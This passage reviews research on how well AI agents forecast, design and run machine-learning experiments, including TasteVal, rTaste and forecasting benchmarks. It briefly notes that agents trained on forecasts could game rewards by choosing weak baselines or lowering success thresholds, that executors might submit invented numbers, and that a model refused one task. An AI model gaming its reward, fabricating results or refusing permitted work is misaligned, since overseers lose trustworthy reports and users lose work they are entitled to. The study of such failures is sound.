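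When Zheng and colleagues compared different inputs, adding the data report raised prediction accuracy from 56.7% with the programs alone to 61.3%. With a report on irrelevant data instead, accuracy was 56.8%. A plan with little information about its data therefore limits how accurate even a good forecaster can be.

DeepSeek did worse when ranking several programs at once, putting the best program first 31.1% of the time. Part of that drop is unavoidable because a longer list has more wrong answers, but the rank correlation was also low, at about 0.23.

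Even a weak forecast can save an agent time if the agent checks it. Zheng and colleagues built an agent that writes several candidate programs, compares them by prediction, and then runs the ones it favours. It considered 3.2 times as many candidates as an agent that relied only on running them, converged six times as fast and got 6% better results. Wrong predictions did limited harm because the agent still used real scores to decide which program to keep.

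In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) did something similar with an agent that had 24 hours on one processor for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model used a knockout tournament to pick which one to run. They had found language models unreliable at forecasting absolute scores, so they asked the model only which candidate was more promising. The table gives the average result on a scale where 0 is the worst score any agent obtained and 1 is the best published score.

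| How the agent chose the next program | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A language model's prediction | 0.711 |
| A prediction after five-minute pilot runs | 0.729 |
| Running every candidate and keeping the best | 0.748 |

Prediction alone captured about 42% of the gain from running every candidate, and prediction with pilot runs captured about 70%. Both versions reached the random chooser's final score in roughly 15 hours. But the advantage was not very consistent. On a randomly selected task, a run with either version beat a run without it about 59% of the time, and the 95% intervals barely excluded 50%.

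Foster and colleagues also tested the choices on 1,000 pairs from earlier runs. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each picked the better candidate 65% to 67% of the time, and combining their reasoning raised this to 69%. Accuracy was 78.5% with five minutes of pilot runs and 84.0% with four hours. But a pilot run is a small experiment, so this improvement comes from obtaining part of the result. Pilot results could also be misleading, and the agent's choices got worse when it saved time by dropping the schedule that adjusts the learning rate during training.

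These accuracies are for pairs with a clear winner. Foster and colleagues discarded near-ties, Zheng and colleagues discarded ambiguous pairs, and even the pairs that Mule and colleagues call hard were about one standard deviation apart. This keeps noise out of the answer key, but a laboratory can't discard close pairs in advance because it doesn't yet know which pairs are close.

### How large will the effect be?

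A laboratory often needs to know how much a change will help, since a tiny gain may not justify a long training run. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested numerical predictions in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*. Three language models proposed and carried out 288 changes to working programs on eight tasks. Half of the requests to these models were for changes that would improve the score, and half were for plausible changes that would worsen it. Five models then read the program, its original score and the exact code change, and predicted the new score.

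| Forecaster | R² | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

If forecasts and results both follow bell curves, a forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would pick the better of two random ideas about 75% of the time, and one with an R² of 0.13 about 62%. Bansal and colleagues calculate under a similar assumption that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first would achieve on average about 70% of the best idea's gain. But accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 on classifying abusive comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, and Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02.

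Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. But any forecaster with incomplete information will show this pattern, because it can't know in advance which ideas will turn out exceptionally well. Somebody who has only the forecast needs to know how large the gain is on average when the model predicts a gain of one standard deviation. For straight-line fits, this is R² divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report, which gives 0.49 / 0.61, or about 0.80 standard deviations, for Opus 5.5 and 0.62 for Kimi K3. A laboratory that took these forecasts at face value would therefore get somewhat smaller gains, on average, than it expected.

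The mix of good and bad ideas probably makes forecasting easier. If all the proposals were serious attempts at improvement, their results would be closer together and R² would tend to be lower. Each idea also ran only once, so nobody knows how much of the remaining error is noise. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the noise in their own experiments by running 24 of them nine times each with new random seeds.

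Predicting a result from a written idea makes sense only if different people who carried out the idea would get similar results. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and for 58 of them the two results differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the other eight ideas left choices open, such as which extra data to use, so the two models in effect ran different experiments.

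### What past experiments add

The forecasters in the last study had no records of earlier experiments on each task. An established laboratory would have them, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much such records help in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They define a research world model as a model that predicts the effect of a given change in a given research setting. They gathered 2,653 records from nine settings, including training several small language models, training in mathematics and coding, and speeding up a finished model. The experiments took 171,862 H100 hours, or nearly 20 years on one H100.

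The forecaster, Claude Opus 5, received a description of the setting and the proposed change. In one condition it also received the records of other experiments in the same setting, which raised the average rank correlation across five settings from 0.51 to 0.77. In another test, the records came only from other settings, and the correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The starting points differ because the tests covered different settings. When the forecaster had to choose 3 of 16 changes to run, records from the same setting reduced regret by 58% on average, and records from other settings by 52%.

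Much of this benefit comes from having records of similar experiments. On one of the small language models, a simple program that averages the results of the most similar past experiments reached a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for Opus 5 without records and 0.90 for Opus 5 with them. The program failed when its records came from other settings. In one case, it predicted that a variant of the Muon training method would help, because Muon variants had mostly helped in those settings. But this setting already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.

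Records mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models on one setting, and the weakest model with records (0.64) slightly outperformed the strongest without them (0.62). More reasoning helped much less. In a longer test, where an agent could run 24 experiments, the best gain the agent found was 16% higher when it started with records from the same setting.

Someone planning the deduplication experiment could expect similar help from records of earlier experiments on the same kind of text and model. The records would be less useful for a new kind of text, and someone would have to pay for the first few hundred runs. The help was also uneven for one target model, where records from other settings improved the ranking but slightly increased the average error in the predicted gains.

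In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 4 billion parameters on nearly 500,000 logged runs to predict everything a program will print, including error messages and its score. Its output matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models tested. It predicted the score to within 5% of the true value 78.1% of the time. But the new programs were for the same 17 tasks as the training runs, and copying a typical score for the task, without reading the program, was that close 55.2% of the time.

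### Knowing when to trust a forecast

A forecaster that is often wrong can still be useful if its confidence shows which forecasts to rely on. A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. The Brier score combines both by averaging the squared error of each probability:

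$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If half of a set of events happen, a forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but gives no information about which events will happen. A forecaster who says 55% for every event that happens and 45% for every event that doesn't discriminates perfectly but is badly underconfident, and scores 0.20.

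In machine learning, a model's confidence has been a useful sign of whether its prediction is correct. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek's accuracy rose with its stated confidence. Ko and colleagues found the same pattern and built an agent that runs a program when the forecast is uncertain. The agent also runs any program it expects to set a new best score, so a false prediction can't become the final answer.

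Results in the natural sciences are very different. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) had specialists write 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers published after March 2025. Multiple-choice questions with three or four possible results made up 40% of the test. The others asked for either a number, which had to fall within an acceptable range, or a description of the outcome. The 15 language models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. Somebody who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and failed all the others would score 10% to 13%.

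The experts were far better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. They rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very feasible). Their accuracy was about 5% on the questions they rated lowest and about 80% on those they rated highest. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% regardless of how confident they were or how predictable they judged the result.

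The experts' ratings also tracked the models' accuracy, so they reflect differences between the questions as well as the experts' knowledge of their own limits. This suggests having an expert decide whether a result is predictable and using a model to predict it only if it is. Sehwag and colleagues found that background facts selected by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points on average, while facts the models supplied themselves usually lowered it.

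Newer models may do better. Gemini 3 Pro leads the leaderboard for Scale AI's *SciPredict* with 25.3%, but the newest dated entry is GPT-5.2 from December 2025. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) is more recent and tests a related skill, judging how likely a claim is given evidence about it. Untrained models could tell likely claims from unlikely ones better than chance, but were systematically underconfident. Telling them to start from 50% improved their calibration slightly but worsened their discrimination. Training on the probabilities improved both and brought the Brier score below 0.25 in every field tested. Only the improvement in calibration carried over to new fields, apparently because a model has to know the subject to tell which claims are true.

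### Why a predictable result is not a sign of a good design

All these studies score the forecaster, and most have it predict which method will do better. Such forecasts can help an engineer choose the best program, but an evaluator can't use them to judge a design, because a method can win in a bad experiment or lose in a good one. For example, a forecast that deduplication will win is no reason to prefer a plan that uses ten models to one that uses two.

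An experiment whose result is certain in advance teaches nothing, however impressive the result. Suppose a plan compares a model trained on deduplicated text with an untrained model. The trained model will score higher 99% of the time, whether or not deduplication helps. Now suppose another plan compares training with and without duplicates, and a forecaster gives deduplication a 50% chance of winning. The second experiment sounds much more worth running. But the 50% could have two very different sources:

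| Design | Chance of a win if deduplication helps | Chance of a win if it doesn't | Forecast | Information about deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an untrained model | 99% | 99% | 99% | 0 bits |
| Comparison with and without duplicates, well measured | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| The same comparison on a benchmark where every model guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The forecast column is based on even odds that deduplication helps. The well-measured comparison is wrong 10% of the time, like the test worth 0.53 bits in the earlier calculation. On the benchmark where every model guesses, chance decides the winner, so the result is as unpredictable as possible but provides no information about deduplication.

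One can see the difference by rearranging the formula for expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(d) = H[p(y \mid d)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[H[p(y \mid \theta, d)]\Big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the result before the experiment. The second is the uncertainty that would remain for somebody who already knew whether deduplication helps. A 50% forecast makes the first term 1 bit but doesn't determine the second. A 99% forecast makes the first term 0.08 bits, so the design can't be very informative on average, whatever the noise.

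An experiment can still be worth running when its outcome is 99% predictable. The unlikely result may matter a lot, as in a safety test, or the direction of the effect may be nearly certain while its size is unknown. The 99% estimate may also be wrong. If a laboratory had skipped every SciPredict experiment whose result a model predicted with high confidence, it would have accepted a false answer most of the time.

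Confusing prediction with quality would do more harm in training. Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues both suggest using their forecasters to improve or filter systems that generate ideas. That makes sense if the goal is a method that wins on a fixed benchmark. But if a scientific agent also chose its own comparison, it could earn a high predicted success rate by choosing a weak baseline, like the untrained model above. It would also be penalized for proposing a careful test of a method that probably doesn't work, even when a null result would save other researchers months.

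Forecasts could help evaluators judge a design if forecasters gave the chance of each result under each rival hypothesis, as in the two middle columns of the table, rather than a single forecast per experiment. If the chances are the same under every hypothesis, the design can't distinguish between the hypotheses. For the deduplication plan, the hypotheses might be that repetition itself does harm and that only the advertisements in the repeated text do. A forecaster who expects the same gain under both hypotheses has found the flaw in the plan without knowing which one is true.

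Forecasts of an experiment's result under each hypothesis are harder to check than ordinary forecasts. Only one of the hypotheses is true in any real experiment, so the result can test only the forecast made under that one. An evaluator could test the others in a simulation by changing which hypothesis is true and rerunning the experiment. Repeating the real experiment would show how much of the uncertainty is noise.

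## Running the proposed experiments so that designs can be graded

An evaluator who doesn't trust forecasts can run the proposals and compare the results. Running all of them, including those a grader would have rejected, also avoids selective labels. The obstacle is cost, which evaluators have reduced by storing results for reuse, running small versions of large experiments and, more recently, having AI systems write the code.

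### Stored tables of results

If there are few enough options, researchers can run every one once and look up the results afterwards. They developed this method for neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good structure for a neural network. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, names NAS-Bench-101 (Ying and colleagues, 2019) as the first table with a stored result for every network in its search space.

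These networks classify small photographs. Each one repeats a building block that, according to *FreeREA* (2022), has at most seven nodes and nine connections, with three types of operation to choose from. There are 423,624 such networks. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) reports that the table covers each network at four training lengths, with three repeats of each, for a total of 5,083,488 trained models.

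An evaluator can use the table to test a search program without training anything. The program picks a network, looks up its accuracy in the table, and then picks the next one. Because the table contains every network, the evaluator can measure how far the program's final choice falls short of the best. The evaluator can also replay the search thousands of times to distinguish good choices from lucky ones. *An Introduction to Neural Architecture Search for Convolutional Networks* (2020) adds that the table's repeated training runs make it possible to simulate trying the same network again.

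Even this answer key is affected by chance. If all the networks were equally good, the highest of 423,624 three-run averages would still exceed the true average by about 2.7 times the standard deviation of single runs. The real networks differ in quality, which reduces the error, but the top network probably ranks first partly by chance.

A table for the deduplication question might cover four similarity thresholds, each applied within snapshots and across them, plus the original text. Five training runs for each of these nine options would produce 45 models and take about 50,000 H100 hours at Penedo and colleagues' average per model. The evaluator could then check how many runs a plan needs. To grade a plan that compares two conditions with two runs each, the evaluator would draw two of the five stored runs for each condition. The share of the 100 possible draws that lead to the same conclusion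 as all ten runs shows roughly how reliable the plan is.

But the table would not help with a plan that used a different benchmark or added a control for advertisements. Covering new options requires more experiments. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) reports that some search methods could not use the first table directly, and offers a second one that covers every combination of five options for each of six connections. That makes 15,625 building blocks, each tested on three collections of images. A full experimental design involves many more than six choices, and nobody can list all the options for most of them in advance.

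### Small trial runs

Training a large language model on every candidate text collection is usually too expensive for a laboratory choosing training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes the standard approach, which is to train small models on each collection and rank the collections by how well those models perform.

*DataDecide* (2025) tests whether the small models rank the collections correctly. Some earlier evidence came from laboratories that had used small models to choose a collection, trained one large model on it and obtained impressive results. They had not trained large models on the rejected collections, so nobody knew whether one of those collections would have produced a better model.

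The *DataDecide* experiments include 25 collections, with both small and large models trained on each. In the version that *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* uses, the small models have 4 million to 90 million parameters and the large ones have 1 billion. The large models' average scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks give the correct ranking. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs that the small models put in the same order:

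$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Twenty-five collections form 300 pairs. High decision accuracy doesn't guarantee that the small models identify the best collection, as this invented example with three collections shows.

| Collection | Large model's score | Small model's score, case 1 | Small model's score, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 31 | 33 |
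| B | 52 | 33 | 31 |
| C | 55 | 32 | 35 |

Decision accuracy is two out of three in both cases. In case 1, the laboratory picks B and loses three points. In case 2, it picks C, the best collection, because the small models' scores misorder only the two worse ones. With many collections, the loss is usually modest if decision accuracy is high. For example, if both sets of scores follow bell curves and decision accuracy is 80%, the collection with the best small-model score has, on average, about 81% of the best collection's advantage over a typical one.

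*DataDecide* tested eight methods that train small models of several sizes and extrapolate the trend. It reports that, for the same amount of compute, none gave better decisions than ranking the collections at a single small size.

Small trial runs can still mislead a laboratory about deduplication, because short training may not reveal the effect and very small models may score near chance on most benchmarks. Someone has to do the large runs at least once to find out whether the small ones are reliable for this question.

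### Automated execution of many ideas

Someone still has to write the code for each experiment. When researchers carried out ideas by hand in the study described earlier, each idea took 103 hours on average. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave this work to an automated executor. A language model receives an idea in ordinary language and an existing training program, then writes the necessary changes to the program. It makes ten attempts in parallel and can revise each one twice. The executor takes the first set of changes that fits into the program, runs the program and returns its score. These steps check whether the code works, but not whether it does what the idea describes.

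Si and colleagues used two research problems: training a small language model from scratch more quickly, and improving the further training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They took 50 ideas from Claude 4.5 Sonnet for each problem and had two different models write the code. The table shows how many ideas produced a valid result.

| Problem | Coded by Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Coded by GPT-5 |
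|---|---|---|
| Mathematics training | 84% | 42% |
| Training from scratch | 90% | 78% |

For the mathematics problem, this means that at least 21 of the 50 ideas worked when Claude coded them but failed when GPT-5 did. An evaluator who had only GPT-5's results could have blamed the ideas. Even if the same implementer codes every competitor's ideas, it may be better at some kinds of idea than others. Si and colleagues acknowledge that many promising ideas failed because the executor could not implement them.

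When the models could learn from earlier results over ten rounds, they found much better methods. Accuracy on the mathematics problem rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task. The time to train a model from scratch fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1. Si and colleagues did not test whether the new methods also work on larger models or other data.

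They then trained another model, Qwen3-30B, using the executed results as its reward. This avoids the biases of a model judge, but the model learned a different shortcut. On the mathematics problem, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. Ideas whose code failed scored zero, so fewer failures could account for the whole gain. If every working idea had only matched the 48% baseline, these averages would mean that the share of ideas that worked rose from 53% to 71%. On the other problem, two simple changes made up 51 of the model's 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 at the end.

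This kind of training also takes a lot of computing. Each round on the second problem ran 128 ideas, each on eight processors for up to 25 minutes, so the 68 rounds took up to 29,000 processor hours. The training can only teach a model to propose better methods, not to design whole experiments, because the comparison, the measure and the data are fixed in advance.

### TasteVal: the same programmer for everyone

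Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* lets the model under test design a series of experiments and learn from the results. To keep programming skill out of the score, they divide the work between two AI systems, called the Researcher and the Coder:

1. The Researcher is the model under test. It reads the task, examines the training and validation data, and describes an experiment in ordinary language. It cannot write or run the experiment's code.
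2. A monitor, which is another language model, rejects the description if it dictates code or is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.
3. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. It writes the code, runs the experiment on one H100 and reports the results, normally including a score on the validation data. A second monitor blocks reports that contain interpretations or advice.
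4. The Researcher decides what the results mean and designs the next experiment.
5. The cycle ends when the experiments have used 40 H100 hours or 120 hours have passed. The final score comes from separate test data that the Researcher never sees.

The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training text, fine-tuning models and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that developers can't train models on them, but they published one task that they did not use. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. In the sample exchange, the Researcher begins with an equal share for each language, about 55.5 million tokens. The collection has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model would read the same Zulu text four to five times. The Researcher must decide whether to use some of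 its 40 hours to find out if this repetition does harm.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. The experts had the same Coder and the same limits, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for comparison.

### From computing time to a score

A model's score is called its compute multiplier:

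$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{H100 hours the expert needed}}{\text{H100 hours the model needed}}$$

The multiplier is the computing time the expert needs to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model needs to reach it. Suppose the expert reaches a score of 1.0 after all 40 hours, while the model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, so the model needed half the computing time. If the model had instead finished at 0.8 after 40 hours, and the expert had passed 0.8 after 10, the multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25.

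Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. They combined the results using geometric means, so that a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1. They compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the results to the human scale. The table gives some of the results, along with each model's final score relative to the expert's.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score relative to expert's |
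|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 was more efficient than the best human attempts, though the interval is too wide to tell by how much. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks, since a model's multipliers on different tasks can differ by orders of magnitude. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but comparing everyone on the other seven gives almost the same figure, 2.25. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because it sets their average performance against the best human attempt.

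The last column is much less dramatic than the multipliers because progress slows during a run. Suppose an expert scores 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.00 after 40, and a model is 0.05 ahead throughout. The model reaches 1.00 in 20 hours, half the expert's time, so its multiplier is 2, but its final score is only 5% higher. Both numbers are correct, but a laboratory that mainly cares about the final result should pay more attention to the 5%.

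Ranking models may not require the full 40 hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers from the first 5 hours, the models' ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking after 40.

### What the fixed Coder changes

A Researcher who can't see the code may miss problems that someone working alone would notice. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The ratio between the two has a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so dividing the work could still help or hurt considerably.

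The experts also had to learn how to write for the Coder. The monitor rejected between five and six of the best experts' descriptions per run, compared with about one in every two runs for Opus 5.5. Vagueness caused 75% of the rejections of human proposals. Rejections used no computing time and became far less frequent later in the experts' runs, so they probably had little effect on the experts' scores. The experts also questioned the Coder's progress, through a separate AI assistant, much more often than the models did.

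A run can score well despite bad experimental practice. In the strongest human runs, participants first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed, yet its multiplier was 1.72. This habit does less harm here than it would elsewhere, because Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have little scoring noise. On noisier tasks, a model with the same habit could easily make Kirouane and Petrocheilos's mistake of interpreting noise for weeks.

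### When the scoring rule is hidden

Researchers often have to decide how to measure progress. Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and had no validation data. On these tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts could see the scoring rule, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with people working under the same conditions.

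When the score was hidden, the models almost always built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. The standard version of *TasteVal* doesn't test how well a model chooses a measure, which a grader of whole designs would want to know because that choice is part of experimental design.

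### A forecasting test with a noise floor

The finished runs also supplied data for a forecasting test. Models read the description of an experiment, along with earlier experiments from the same run and their scores, and predicted the described experiment's validation score. The test used 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four tasks.

Jaffe and Sherburn divide each forecast's error by the typical change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. If the score has been changing by 0.05 from one experiment to the next and a forecast misses by 0.02, the error is 0.4. Using the previous score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gives 0.561.

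No forecaster could get the error down to zero, because the same experiment gives different scores when run again. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate from the repeated runs of 24 experiments that even a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average score would have an error of 0.211. They call this a lower bound because it leaves out differences in how the Coder might interpret the same description. The best models' error is about halfway between this floor and 0.608, the error of the simplest forecast. About a third of the simplest forecast's error is therefore noise that no forecaster could remove, even on tasks chosen for their reliable scoring.

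### One score for a whole series

*TasteVal* gives one score for a series of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, and its multiplier can't show which were well designed. A poor experiment might happen to lead to a good idea, and a careful one might rule out an approach without improving the score.

Scoring the whole series has some advantage over rewarding each experiment for its immediate gain, because it can credit experiments that help indirectly. An experiment that only measures noise improves nothing itself, but it can prevent a Researcher from wasting ten hours on a false improvement.

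The method also requires a metric to improve. It could score a search for the best deduplication settings, but not a study of whether repetition itself harms a model. If repetition is harmless, a good series of experiments would show that convincingly without improving the metric.

### rTaste: running even the last choice

In Kanke's *rTaste*, agents choose the question as well as the experiment. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing. They read each paper twice, once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies, and proposed five small experiments each time. One attempt produced nothing because the model's provider refused the request, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

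Before any of its five experiments ran, the agent had to register a hypothesis, a method and an event that would count as success for each one, such as a difference of more than five percentage points. It then estimated the probability of each event and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the code, without access to the forecasts, the ranking or the name of the model that had proposed the experiment. Each experiment could use one A100, an older data-centre processor than the H100, for up to 45 minutes.

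Kanke had the executors attempt all 415 experiments, including those the agents ranked last, and 412 produced a result. To prevent an executor from submitting invented numbers, Kanke deleted its results and reran its code on a new machine. Three model auditors then assessed whether each experiment was valid, whether it followed the registered plan and how valuable it was. Before the experiments ran, two of the same three models had searched for earlier work to judge whether each experiment was new.

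By these judgements, 194 of the experiments (47%) were sound, valuable and new. Of these, only 73 also went beyond the original paper in a way that most researchers would not have thought of. About three in five experiments from the four larger models met all three criteria, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models.

There is little evidence in Kanke that agents chose better experiments by ranking them than by taking the one they had written down first. The top-ranked experiment was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. That was 3 percentage points better than choosing the experiment written first, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15. The two were the same experiment 47% of the time. If Kanke had run only the top-ranked experiments, they would have looked fairly good, and this comparison would not have been possible.

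The agents also seemed to prefer experiments that would come out as planned. The registered event occurred for 47% of first choices and 29% of last choices. These agents knew that all five experiments would run, so an agent that had to spend its own budget might rank more carefully.

### Success, soundness and information

Whether the registered event occurred is a poor measure of whether an experiment was worthwhile. Of the 369 sound experiments, 135 produced the event the agent had registered. Reviewers, who were again language models, found the evidence informative in half of the other 234, usually because it counted against the hypothesis. They found it inconclusive in 20% of the 135. An evaluator who graded experiments by whether the event occurred would have failed about 117 informative ones and passed about 27 inconclusive ones.

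Part of the problem is that agents set their own thresholds. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis, but the three agents that had registered a difference of 5 points succeeded and the one that had registered 8 failed. Training a model so that its registered events occur more often would teach it to set lower thresholds.

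Soundness was not a good guide either. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but only 38% of Luna's sound experiments produced informative evidence, compared with 74% of Sol's. Many of Luna's experiments ran correctly and followed their plans but left their questions open.

### Auditors who saw the results

Language models gave all these verdicts, and the auditors could see the results. They ranked sound experiments higher when the registered event had occurred. Kanke attributes this mostly to the clearer evidence those experiments gave, which is plausible, but outcome bias would produce the same pattern. The reviewers also had the results when they judged how obvious each idea was. They were told to answer as they would have before the run, but nobody has checked whether that instruction worked.

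Kanke tested whether the auditors could find serious faults. Another model inserted one known defect into a copy of each of ten experiments. The auditors' majority verdict caught eight of the ten defects and raised no false alarms on the originals. With such a small sample, the true share of missed defects could be from about 3% to 56%.

The auditors agreed moderately with each other on validity and value, but poorly on whether an experiment had followed its plan, where kappa for the three pairs of auditors ranged from 0.09 to 0.32. They judged 18% of the experiments coded by Opus 5.5 unsound, compared with 3% of those coded by GPT-6.1 Sol. Kanke alternated the two executors across papers so that each would code experiments for every model, but the verdict on an individual experiment could still depend on which executor coded it.

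*rTaste* has no human comparison, so we don't know whether researchers would have ranked their own proposals any better. Each agent also worked on each paper only once in each role, so we can't tell how much the results would change if the same agents tried again.

### Original authors as judges

Human experts can also judge the finished research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model's tabular input data have changed from the data it was built for. The agents could not find the answers online. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' results.

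The method is partly a response to the unreliability of ordinary peer review. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, though they found some minor results interesting.

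The designs had serious weaknesses. The agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small, sometimes artificial datasets and abandoned them after finding no effect. If three hypotheses are all true and an agent tests each with 20% power, it will wrongly abandon all three 51% of the time. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and concluded that no such signal would, which the author who reviewed the paper called "a huge leap".

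More time would probably not have solved the problem. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours, and both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments.

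Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so reviewers that reject everything would have looked just as accurate. The result might suggest that AI reviewers can judge research quality even when agents can't produce it, but testing this properly would require some good papers as well.

The original authors were also imperfect judges. They knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Their scores also covered the writing, which both found very hard to follow, so a rejection did not reflect the experimental design alone. The detailed reviews and the agents' logs show the design faults clearly in these cases, but reading them takes experts days. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, although a run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems.

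Opus 4.8 did much better in *TasteVal*, where its final scores matched those of the best human experts on average. The two studies used different software and tasks, so several things could explain the difference. One likely reason is that in *TasteVal* the model received feedback after nearly every experiment on whether its score had improved. In the case studies, the agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and they accepted weak evidence too soon.
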